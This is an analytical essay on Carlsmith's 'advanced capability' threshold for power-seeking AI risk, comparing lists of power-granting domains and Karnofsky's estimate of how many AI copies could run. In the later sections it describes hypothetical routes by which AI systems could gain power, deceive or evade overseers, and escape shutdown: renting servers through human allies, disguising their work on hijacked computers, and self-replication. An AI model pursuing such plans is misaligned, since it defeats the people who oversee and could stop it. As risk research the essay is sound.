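# Advanced capability in power-granting domains as a threshold for AI risk

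## What the threshold says and what it is for

In the study of AI risk, an AI system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or strategy. Some researchers use this as a capability threshold, at which they begin to treat a system as posing a new kind or degree of risk. They use it to identify which AI systems could endanger humanity's control of its own future if they sought power. Most software could not, since its owners would switch it off, as they would a route planner that began to seek power.

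The standard wording comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. The idea descends from a list of AI "superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. Carlsmith's report sets out a six-step argument that humanity could permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070, and the first step needed a description of those systems. He later condensed the report for an Oxford University Press collection, as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*. Critics also work from his version of the argument. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* treats it as a leading formulation.

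### The definition, phrase by phrase

Carlsmith's definition covers any AI system that "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks", where doing those tasks at an advanced level would "grant significant power in today's world". Most of the wording is specific, but a few phrases are open to interpretation.

Because the threshold requires only "some set of tasks", a system can qualify without outperforming humans at everything, or even at everything that brings power. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, social persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy, but the list is not exhaustive. He also sets no minimum number of tasks, so on a literal reading, one would be enough.

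The threshold is set at the level of "the best humans", so a system that writes software as well as a typical programmer does not qualify. The phrase could mean individuals or whole organisations with their staff and equipment, and the difference matters a good deal in practice.

By "power" Carlsmith means roughly the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computing resources, political influence and control of infrastructure all qualify. He does not say how much power is "significant". The closest he comes to a figure is in a later step of the argument, where he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage as a mark of high-impact power-seeking, but that figure measures harm rather than how much power a skill must bring.

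Tasks are on the list because doing them extremely well can bring power. Persuasion is an example. Almost anyone can talk a friend into seeing a film, and little follows from it, but someone who could talk most of an electorate into backing a candidate would hold real power. The definition concerns the power a task can bring, not the power a system already has, so a system in a laboratory with no internet connection and no money can have advanced capabilities while holding no power.

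"In today's world" ties the threshold to a date. Carlsmith was writing in 2021, and he grants that the power a skill brings can shift dramatically as society and technology change. How much power hacking skill brings, for instance, depends on the defences of the time. He does not say whether "today" should stay fixed at 2021 or be updated. Updating it makes more sense, because the threshold is meant to identify systems that could be dangerous in the world where they operate. Assessors then have to review the list of domains periodically.

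*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of terms in the field, describes how the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. Officials first set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that they had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. The review calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, in which lawmakers choose a proxy for the thing they care about and the proxy stops tracking it. Carlsmith's wording is less prone to this problem than a hardware figure because it refers to power directly, but no one can tell from a specification sheet whether a system meets it.

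Carlsmith clarifies that the system may consist of many smaller systems working together. For example, one program might find flaws in software, another might write the code to exploit them, and a third might move through the network once inside. Together they might surpass a first-rate human hacker even if none of them could match one alone. An assessor who tested each program separately would miss this.

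Carlsmith also clarifies that the system should suffice to automate the task almost fully. A tool that lets a chemist work ten times faster gives that chemist uplift, an improvement in how well people perform a task with an AI system compared with without it. Uplift can be dangerous if misused, but it does not meet Carlsmith's condition. The restriction suits his worry about systems that act against the wishes of the people around them, because if a task still needs a willing human at some essential step, that human can refuse.

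### The job the condition does

Carlsmith wanted to identify systems whose power-seeking, if it occurred, would be worth taking seriously as a way practically all humans could be disempowered. A system can be far above the threshold and not seek power at all. He also judges the danger "in aggregate", so no single system has to be capable of taking over the world. Many systems of similar ability, competing in some matters and cooperating in others, could together leave humans without control.

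Two further conditions affect whether a system would seek power. A system has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and their environment. Carlsmith calls a system that meets all three conditions an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

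The capability condition thus concerns means, and the other two concern motive. Carlsmith makes the same division in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022. He says that advanced capability makes a system powerful enough to be dangerous if it goes wrong, and that the worry about incentives to seek power depends on planning and awareness.

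Carlsmith ties the threshold to power, rather than only to how much damage a system might do, because a capable agent seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. A plane crash does not do this, and neither does nuclear contamination, however hard it is to clean up. He calls the behaviour he fears misaligned power-seeking, meaning an AI system's unintended pursuit of power because of problems with its objectives. A system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how such a failure would go uncorrected until it threatened humanity as a whole.

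Carlsmith's estimates leave much uncertain even if the threshold is crossed. In 2021 he put the chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65%. He put the chance of the whole chain of events, ending in existential catastrophe, at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. This second estimate is lower because it includes several further steps. Developers must have strong incentives to build such systems, must find it much harder to align them than to make them superficially attractive, and must deploy some that go on to seek power in damaging ways. The power-seeking must then grow until humanity is permanently disempowered, and that outcome must amount to an existential catastrophe.

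One can object to the power-seeking argument without objecting to the threshold. Thorstad disputes the use of mathematical theorems to show that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a system to seek power, but one that outperforms every human hacker would still have the means to gain it.

### Why not AGI or superintelligence

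Carlsmith considered several of the other terms available in 2021 for a dangerous level of AI. Human-level AI can mean a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human, one that can do anything a given human can do, or a level of automation at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than workers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can learn or perform about as wide a range of tasks as a human, though usage varies. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

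Carlsmith declined to require any of these because he thinks humanity could lose control to a system that falls short of them. All of them require breadth or overall parity with humans, and a system could lack both and still excel at work that brings power. He chose his condition partly because even a specialised system can be very dangerous. A threshold set at AGI would miss such a system.

He has a different complaint about "transformative AI", a term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that disempowered all humans would be transformative, but that is the outcome he is trying to forecast, and a warning sign has to come before the event. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, sorts the terms by whether they describe the form of the technology, the path by which developers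 might reach it, its effects on society or the particular capabilities that make it risky. AGI and superintelligence seem to belong with the terms for form, and transformative AI with the terms for social effects. Advanced capability refers to risky skills, which an assessor can at least hope to test before the effects arrive.

### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith sets a low bar, and says that he errs on the side of a condition that is necessary for danger (every dangerous system meets it) over one that is sufficient (every system that meets it is dangerous). His definition may therefore include systems that would not be much of a threat alone, or even all together, and he asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities.

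He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. His later discussion of how AI systems might compete with humans for power suggests why. Success depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it meets. A threshold based only on capability leaves out the second factor, so how alarming a given level of capability is might depend on how well defended the world is.

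Where more precision is wanted, Carlsmith prefers a stricter threshold, at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold includes cost, which the main definition leaves out, and it is easier to picture because an economy in that condition would look very different from the present one. He does not adopt it as his official threshold because he thinks the threats could arise before machines reach it. He expects much of his discussion to apply to these stronger systems too, and he invites readers who want a sharper definition to use one.

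These qualifications tend to drop out when people restate the condition. The phrase from the 2022 talk, "powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong", sounds like a sufficient condition, which the report carefully avoided claiming. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives the capability step of the argument as the ability to perform "many important tasks at or above human level". A system that matched ordinary staff at bookkeeping, translation and scheduling could satisfy Hadshar's wording but would fail Carlsmith's, while one that surpassed every human hacker but could do little else would satisfy Carlsmith's and probably fail hers. Two people using these different wordings could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system had crossed the threshold.

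### Skill, power and harm

Chess programs show why skill and power need separate treatment. The best ones have long been stronger than any human player, and Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess and other board games, as an agentic planner. But mastery of chess gives a program no power over money, infrastructure or people, so it does not count as an advanced capability in his sense.

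Suppose governments agreed to settle territorial disputes by playing chess. The chess program would be no better than before, but chess would have become a power-granting domain, a field in which exceptional skill can be turned into power given how the world is. Even then, the program would gain no power until someone let it play, and little if every government had an equally strong program. Eric Drexler, whose distinction Carlsmith cites, calls superhuman skill at a task a "supercapability" and reserves "superpower" for power that prevails over actual opposition. Bostrom's "superpowers" are closer to Drexler's supercapabilities. Even gaining power need not lead to harm, since a program that won every match might hand its winnings to a government that used them well.

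Even in power-granting domains, a highly skilled system can face large obstacles to gaining power. A system that excels at science may still need laboratories, workers and time for physical experiments. To get more computing power, a system has to buy, rent, steal or manufacture it, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. Carlsmith lists such obstacles partly to make the point that getting and keeping power is harder than seeking it.

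### The questions for an assessor

Someone who has to judge whether a particular system is over the line needs to answer these questions, in this order:

1. Which domains bring power, given how the world is now?
2. In each domain, whom must the system outperform, in what numbers, and how reliably?
3. How well does it in fact perform? Hacking, research and engineering often allow a direct check on the result, whereas persuasion and strategy depend on how other people respond.
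4. If it clears the bar in a single domain, is that enough?
5. If it is far above the best humans in some domains and well below them in others, how should the assessor judge the whole?

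## Choosing the domains: which skills bring power

Carlsmith leaves his list of power-granting tasks open. Other researchers and AI companies have drawn up their own lists, which differ a good deal, largely because they were made for different purposes. Someone worried about terrorism needs a list of ways to do damage, which will differ from a list of ways to gain power.

### The main lists

Bostrom asked which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of his 2014 book, lists his six "superpowers". Intelligence amplification would let an AI make itself smarter, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation would help it escape human control and win support. Hacking would get it hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research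 could give it military force and surveillance, and economic productivity would earn the money to pay for a takeover. Carlsmith draws on this list, and his own is similar, although it has no separate entry for AI research.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wrote the list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* to help developers test whether an AI model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm could come from a person misusing the model or from the model's own misalignment, so the nine entries include both skills useful to an attacker and skills that help a model evade its overseers. The list leaves out generally useful skills, such as understanding text, even though these could matter for both misuse and misalignment.

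Two lists from 2026 are about loss of control, the possibility that humans can no longer steer or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven relevant capabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties and uses them to sort 19 earlier studies. The two lists share five entries. Only the second includes goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal from training), reward hacking (scoring well through unintended shortcuts) and self-preservation. These are closer to tendencies than to skills. In Carlsmith's scheme they would concern whether a system seeks power or how it goes wrong, and a capability threshold would leave them out.

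AI companies need lists to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capabilities on such lists tripwires. To his knowledge, all the major efforts to define or test for them by December 2024 fell into four domains or similar ones: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy, by which he means ways an AI could build up resources without humans in the loop. Google DeepMind's framework at that time included a threshold for helping non-experts develop known biological threats. Anthropic's counted any capability that would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and the company began with biological weapons. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

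OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a shorter list. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three areas, which The Decoder lists as biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also has research categories for risks it understands less well, including autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the list may change again.

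| List | Purpose | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Find the skills that would help an AI take control of the world | Intelligence amplification; strategizing; social manipulation; hacking; technology research; economic productivity |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Identify systems whose power-seeking could disempower humans | Scientific research; engineering; business, military and political strategy; hacking; persuasion and manipulation |
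| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Tell developers what to test for | Cyber-offense; deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; weapons acquisition; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness; self-proliferation |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Decide when costly precautions should begin | Basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons; cyber operations; discovery of software vulnerabilities; persuasion; AI research and development |
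| OpenAI, 2025 | Track new risks of severe harm | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Describe what could enable loss of control | Agentic capabilities; deception; theory of mind; situational awareness; oversight evasion; persuasion; autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2026 | Judge the evidence for loss of control | Strategic deception; persuasion; situational awareness; agency; autonomous replication; self-preservation; reward hacking; goal misgeneralization |

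Business skill shows how much a list's purpose affects what it includes. Bostrom and Carlsmith both include it because money brings power. None of the other lists gives it an entry, though Shevlane and colleagues mention earning revenue under self-proliferation. The others probably leave it out because a model that earns money honestly does no obvious damage. But Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. An assessor who used OpenAI's three categories to apply Carlsmith's threshold would not look for business skill.

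Concealment skills are prominent on the lists about loss of control, but have no separate entry on Bostrom's or Carlsmith's. Deception and oversight evasion don't bring in money or computing power by themselves. They help a system keep what it gets, since humans can stop power-seeking more easily once they notice it. For Carlsmith's purposes, they seem better treated as skills that make other skills more effective than as separate domains.

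### A test for inclusion

The definition asks whether a task would grant significant power if someone did it at an advanced level. An assessor can break this down into three questions about each skill:

1. What resource does the skill yield?
2. How much more does superhuman skill yield than expert skill?
3. What else limits the yield?

The resource might be money, computing power, political influence or control of infrastructure. If the assessor cannot name one, the skill probably does not belong on the list.

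The second question is needed because some skills can't be improved much beyond the human level. A superhuman bookkeeper could not make a company's accounts balance any better than a good accountant can. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this point in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's argument suggests that a supercomputer would compare to a man as a man does to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not control what the mouse does.

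The third question covers everything a system needs besides skill, such as capital, laboratories or a cooperative human. It also covers the people who would try to stop the system. Fraud, for example, looks lucrative, but Karnofsky points out that early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using similar AI, before losses grew very large.

#### Hacking

Few skills give access to as many different resources as hacking. Carlsmith notes that a system able to break into computers easily could steal money and information, obtain more computing power and take control of automated infrastructure.

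It also seems possible to do much better than human experts. People take time to find a new software vulnerability, and defenders can usually issue a patch before too many others turn up. Karnofsky suggests that an AI that produced very valuable attacks in large enough numbers might overwhelm the people who write the patches. To indicate the scale, he cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two exploits and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. That figure measures the victims' losses, which are a poor guide to what the attackers gained.

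The power that hacking brings has substantial limits. A vulnerability is only one part of a successful attack, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. Some operations also need a person on site. Hacking belongs on the list of power-granting skills, but its place there depends on the state of computer security more than any other skill's does.

#### AI research

AI research is harder to classify because it produces better AI. A system that excelled at it would have no more money or influence than before, and the improved models would belong to whoever owned the computers. It might not qualify on a strict reading of the first question. The case for including it is that it could quickly supply the other skills on the list.

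Karnofsky writes that in 2024 the top frontier AI research teams probably each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers. He estimates that if an AI could do their work, running many copies could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of people. A lead of a few months over competitors might then become a very large difference in capability. An AI with superhuman skill, or even many copies of one with expert skill, could therefore achieve far more than today's human teams.

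Limited computing power might hold back AI-driven AI research, since new ideas need experiments and training runs. Chip factories and the machines that equip them are also scarce. Carlsmith adds that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI can peter out. Karnofsky gives another reason to keep AI research on the list, which applies even if the loop never takes off. Developers are likely to push hard for skill at AI research, which gives fast experimental feedback and needs little physical work, so it may appear before skill at research in general and serve as an early warning. That is a good reason to test for it, but the case that it brings power directly is weaker, so an assessor should probably mark it as a domain that brings power through other domains.

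#### Protein-structure prediction

Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. The resource they provide is knowledge, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. Superhuman skill yields more of this knowledge than expert skill, because finding a structure in the laboratory can take a long time.

The third question is the reason to leave protein-structure prediction off the list. Someone who knows a protein's structure still has to design a molecule, make it, test it on cells and patients, and manufacture it, and structure prediction helps with only part of this. Most of the resulting money or influence would go to whoever could do the rest. Carlsmith also lists classifying proteins among the tasks that do not seem to require agentic planning, at least at current levels of performance. Protein-structure prediction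 is therefore, like chess, a supercapability that brings little power by itself.

By contrast, a system able to carry out the whole programme of drug research could gain power because it is useful. Carlsmith imagines unusually intelligent chimpanzees who can design a vaccine during a pandemic, and he thinks people would find it hard to refuse their help even if giving them influence was risky. The result of the test therefore depends on how finely an assessor divides the work, since a narrow task can fail even when the larger field that contains it passes. It seems best to define a domain broadly enough that success in it delivers something other people want or fear.

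#### Stock trading

Trading makes money, which can buy almost any other resource, and the best human traders already make billions. Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about how much further an AI could go. One thought it might gather trillions and give its owners considerable power. Another replied that the world would close the electronic markets and make people sign on paper in person before it let a single trader become so dominant. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping business with self-driving vehicles, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

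Governments might not act quickly to close the markets, but an AI system's trading profits would still be limited. Large trades move prices against the trader, and rivals with similar systems would compete away much of the profit. The system would also need starting capital and a legal account to hold its gains. Even so, it could make enough to rent computers or pay people. Trading is a borderline case, and an assessor could reasonably place it under business strategy, as one of several ways to raise money.

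### Persuasion

Persuasion, under various names, appears on every list in the table except OpenAI's. OpenAI tested for it until April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate models for persuasion, even though recent models had reached the "medium" level of risk.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. According to The Decoder, the framework now includes a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These criteria suggest why persuasion was excluded, though the explanation is an inference. It may have failed on measurement, since it is hard to know why someone changed their mind, or on immediacy, since a campaign works gradually.

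Some experts welcomed the new framework's clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others voiced concern (Fortune, 2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents, so whether the company "tracks" persuasion depends on which document one reads. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said that this document describes how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

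The argument for including persuasion is that people can vote, work, send money or unlock a door for a system that persuades them. Karnofsky would set the tripwire at a dramatic increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, for instance in the number of votes changed per dollar. Rich people and owners of large computing clusters could then turn their wealth into political influence more easily. Restrictions might not help, because they would leave the advantage to those willing to break them. He also treats such an increase as a warning of something worse, such as an AI that could persuade employees to bypass their own company's safeguards.

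Karnofsky concedes that it is unclear whether extreme powers of persuasion can exist. People have firm loyalties, and they hear from more than one side. If every candidate used an equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. It is also unclear what a company should do about a persuasive model, and Karnofsky suggests that in some cases the best policy might be to let everyone use it.

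These are good reasons to be unsure how much power superhuman persuasion would bring, but they do not show that it would bring little. OpenAI's criteria also have a different purpose from Carlsmith's definition. A company can reasonably decline to track a skill it cannot measure, but being hard to measure does not make a skill bring less power. Persuasion easily passes the first question of the test above, and the doubt is about the second. An assessor applying Carlsmith's threshold should keep persuasion on the list but be less certain about it than about hacking.

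### Biology

Biological weapons are on nearly every list that companies use, but they do not fit easily on a list of ways to gain power, because a pathogen destroys things. Karnofsky cites a United Nations estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic caused trillions of dollars in lost output, none of which went to anyone else. Two of his six tripwires concern biological and chemical weapons because the damage could be so great. In both he imagines a human attacker, either an amateur or a state programme, with an AI as adviser. This is uplift, so it does not meet Carlsmith's condition, which requires a system that can do the work almost entirely without people.

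Carlsmith gives a reply under the heading of destructive capacity. Power is partly relative, so an AI system could gain power relative to humans by weakening them. It could also coerce people by threatening to use a weapon. Governments can often deter one another from using such weapons because each can strike back, but an AI might have no "return address" to strike at and, unlike a human terrorist, would not fall ill from a pathogen.

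The reply works better for a system that already has some independence. An AI that relies on human technicians to run its servers would harm itself by killing them. It would also need someone to obtain materials and grow the pathogen, and tighter controls on DNA synthesis could stop it at that stage. Biology seems to belong on Carlsmith's list mainly as a part of scientific research, where the same skill can produce a vaccine that people will pay for or a weapon that they fear. It deserves the separate entry it usually gets when a company is deciding whether to release a model to the public, because a weapon in a user's hands would be a disaster whether or not anyone gained power from it.

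### Robots, factories and weapons

Most of the lists say little about physical work. Karnofsky leaves it out on purpose. He pictures an AI that interacts with the world digitally, like a remote employee who can write code and hold conversations but cannot visit a site. He wanted a short list of capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, and he mentions research in robotics and surveillance as possible later additions. This choice has some merit, because a system that can pay or persuade people can have them do physical work for it, and research on AI may give early notice of progress in robotics.

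The omission matters more for a threshold about power. Someone has to build the chips and keep the electricity on, and as long as humans do this work, they can stop doing it. A system that could run factories better than the best human teams would remove one of the main checks on it. Carlsmith includes engineering among his examples and thinks control over general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing would be especially important, because it would widen the range of things a system could build or do.

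*The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes benchmarks for AI capabilities that threaten national security. Its three main categories are weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous or semi-autonomous military functions, particularly those with physical effects. Karnofsky's and OpenAI's lists also lack a separate entry for the third category. Carlsmith covers military strategy, but flying drones better than any pilot is a different skill from planning a campaign.

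Physical production and operating weapons both pass the first two questions. They are weak on the third for now, because a system needs machines to use these skills, and machines are expensive and slow to build. It would be sensible to put both on the list and to expect them to bring more power as computers control more of the equipment.

### Which combination would be enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities would allow an AI system to escape human control. It says such a system would broadly need to be able to hide its behaviour from overseers, plan and act autonomously, and resist attempts to regain control. The report also warns that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand, so that even an agreed threshold would be hard to apply.

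Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to involve several dangerous capabilities together, and they call for research into which combinations are worst. They add that a model may not need every skill itself, because a user can supply what is missing, or the model can hire humans or enlist other AI systems. A gap in a system's abilities is therefore less reassuring than it seems, especially if the missing skill is cheap to hire. Uuk and colleagues assess each of their eight properties separately and do not model how the properties contribute jointly. The lists help an assessor decide what to examine, but no one can yet say how many entries a system must score highly on, or which ones.

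### How the list changes

How much power a skill gives an AI system depends on where people deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Assessors should consider these differences when judging a particular system, but they don't justify a separate list of domains for each system.

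Changes in society can alter how much power a skill brings, which is a reason to revise the list. Suppose a hacker breaks into the computers of a car factory where people do most of the assembly. The hacker can halt production but cannot make the workers build something else. If robots do the assembly, the same break-in might let the hacker use the factory. Automated weapons would make hacking more powerful still, because a hacker who controlled them would have military force without having to persuade any soldiers. Carlsmith expects much more of the world's infrastructure to be automated by the time APS systems exist, so hacking could become a far greater source of power even if hackers became no more skilful.

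Other changes would make a skill less valuable. Better software repair would make hacking less useful, and tighter limits on automated trading would reduce what a trading system could earn. Protein-structure prediction might become more valuable if automated laboratories could turn a digital design into a finished product without human staff. That would remove the main reason for leaving it off the list. An assessor should record the assumptions behind each entry, such as how much of industry needs human labour and how quickly defenders repair their software, so that the list can be revised when conditions change.

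## Setting the bar: better than whom, in what numbers and how reliably

After choosing the domains, an assessor still has to decide how good a system must be in each one. "Outperforms the best humans" only partly settles this. In hacking, for example, an assessor could compare a system with one outstanding hacker or with the whole staff of an intelligence agency, test one copy or ten thousand, and require success nearly every time or once in twenty tries. With the same test results, the system could meet the standard under some of these choices and fall well short under others.

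### One expert, a team or an organisation

A system is easiest to compare with individuals, because an assessor can give the same task to the system and to a few leading experts. But Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful human actors are countries, companies and other groups equipped with technology. He also concedes that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human collectives, which would have the best technology of their time, including AI systems that behave as intended.

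Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and build on them. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's accumulated work and from banks, the internet and other means of coordination, and has little to do with his own intelligence. Grace thinks that even within one society, geniuses live roughly as everyone else does.

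A system twice as smart as any human would therefore not have technology twice as good. It could only buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. By her estimate, someone who expects a system slightly smarter than one person to build better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

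This is a good argument against expecting one system slightly more capable than the best human to take over quickly. It is weaker when applied to AI systems in general, for reasons Grace mostly grants. AI systems can read much of what humans have written, and she guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. Carlsmith adds that AI systems can form groups and use technology too. Some fields also depend on a few exceptional people. A single researcher can find a serious software flaw, so comparing AI with individual humans seems more informative for hacking than for building a bomb.

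The standard set by "the best humans" also rises as their technology improves. Grace points out that an AI agent that made art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting each new AI capability as a tool, an independent AI system may never be far ahead of them. She expects tools to close the gap best on large, one-off tasks such as advanced science, where the time spent operating the tool hardly matters. An agent would keep more of an advantage in fast exchanges, such as a strategic contest that changes from minute to minute.

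The right comparison depends on what the assessor wants to know. To find out whether a system could overcome opposition, an assessor should compare it with the people who would oppose it, probably a well-equipped team with its own AI. Comparing it with one expert gives an earlier warning and fits Carlsmith's preference for a low bar. But a large enough number of less skilled systems might also be dangerous, and a comparison with the best individual would miss them.

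### Many copies at human level

Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not have to be better than the best humans to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines systems that can do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker can do. He assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers whether they could succeed. Like Carlsmith's capability condition, his argument is about means, and it does not address motive.

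The argument relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing that went into training could therefore run a copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
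4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of running time.

The developer could use the same amount of computing to run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky says this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

The figure of 317 million is the total running time in years, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on the speed of the computers. Computers that took a year to train the system could run 317 million copies at once, while computers that took 100 days could run about 1.2 billion. Copies could also work around the clock. If each worked at a human pace and an employee works 2,000 hours a year, 317 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion employees.

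These numbers are only as reliable as their two inputs, which nobody has measured for a system of this kind. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, the total would fall to about 32 million copies. If each needed a thousand times as much, it would fall to 317,000, still about three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, although he says her central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his do.

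Grace's and Karnofsky's arguments are more compatible than they seem. Grace expects achievements on the scale of a society's only from something as large as a society, and 317 million copies of an AI system would be that large. She also accepts that many AI systems could make great progress if their combined abilities exceeded those of a large human workforce.

How much extra copies of an AI system add depends on the work. Carlsmith notes that human organisations have their greatest advantage over individuals on tasks that people can divide and do in parallel. Copies should help most on the same tasks. A million copies could search a million programs for flaws, but they might not produce a better military strategy than one copy. Similarly, a thousand ordinary chess players voting on each move would probably lose to a champion. More copies also would not speed up laboratory work that is limited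 by how fast bacteria grow.

#### Replies to the argument from copies

The simplest reply is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky grants in Cold Takes that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or exploit security holes so that a company's computers seemed to be doing ordinary work. Both plans require skill at persuasion, hacking or concealment. He assumes that each copy could be as skilled as an unusually well-paid professional, such as a scientist or software engineer, so "merely human-level" here means well above the average person.

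Another reply is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that if AI systems coordinated against humans, the relevant comparison would be between the total number and resources of the AI systems and those of humans. This answer works only if most of the systems take the same side. If half of them helped defend people, a large AI population would strengthen the defence as well as the attack. Carlsmith expects the world by then to have better ways to detect and resist harmful AI behaviour, some of them using AI. The argument from copies therefore depends heavily on how many systems go wrong together, which a capability test cannot determine.

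Karnofsky expects some warning signs, which might let people stop trouble early, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which a population can go from peace to open conflict quickly once enough people see a chance of winning. He also doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few copies of an AI system. If computing power were plentiful and mostly used for other things, one escaped system could make money, rent servers and create more copies of itself.

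Another reason for doubt, Grace argues, is that AI systems' work might enrich only their owners, who could sell it and keep the proceeds. A hundred million copies would then produce a lot of value without gaining any property. This seems the most likely initial arrangement, and it would last as long as the owners controlled the computers.

These replies make a takeover by human-level copies less certain, but they do not justify testing only one copy. Carlsmith allows many smaller systems to count as one, so a group of copies that together outperformed the best human teams would meet his condition even if no single copy could match a leading expert. An assessor should test as large a group as the system's operator could afford to run.

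### Speed and cost

The price of running a copy determines how many copies an operator can afford, so an assessor has to consider cost and numbers together. Carlsmith's main definition does not mention cost, so a system that surpassed every human scientist but cost $1 million an hour to run would satisfy it, even though almost no one could afford to use the system for long.

A system can gain an advantage from speed even if it is no more skilled than people. For example, a system that finds software flaws no better than a good human team, but in a day rather than a month, may exploit them before anyone repairs them. Grace suggests that doing a task twice as fast is twice as good only where thinking time limits the work. In medicine, a faster thinker would still have to wait for trial results.

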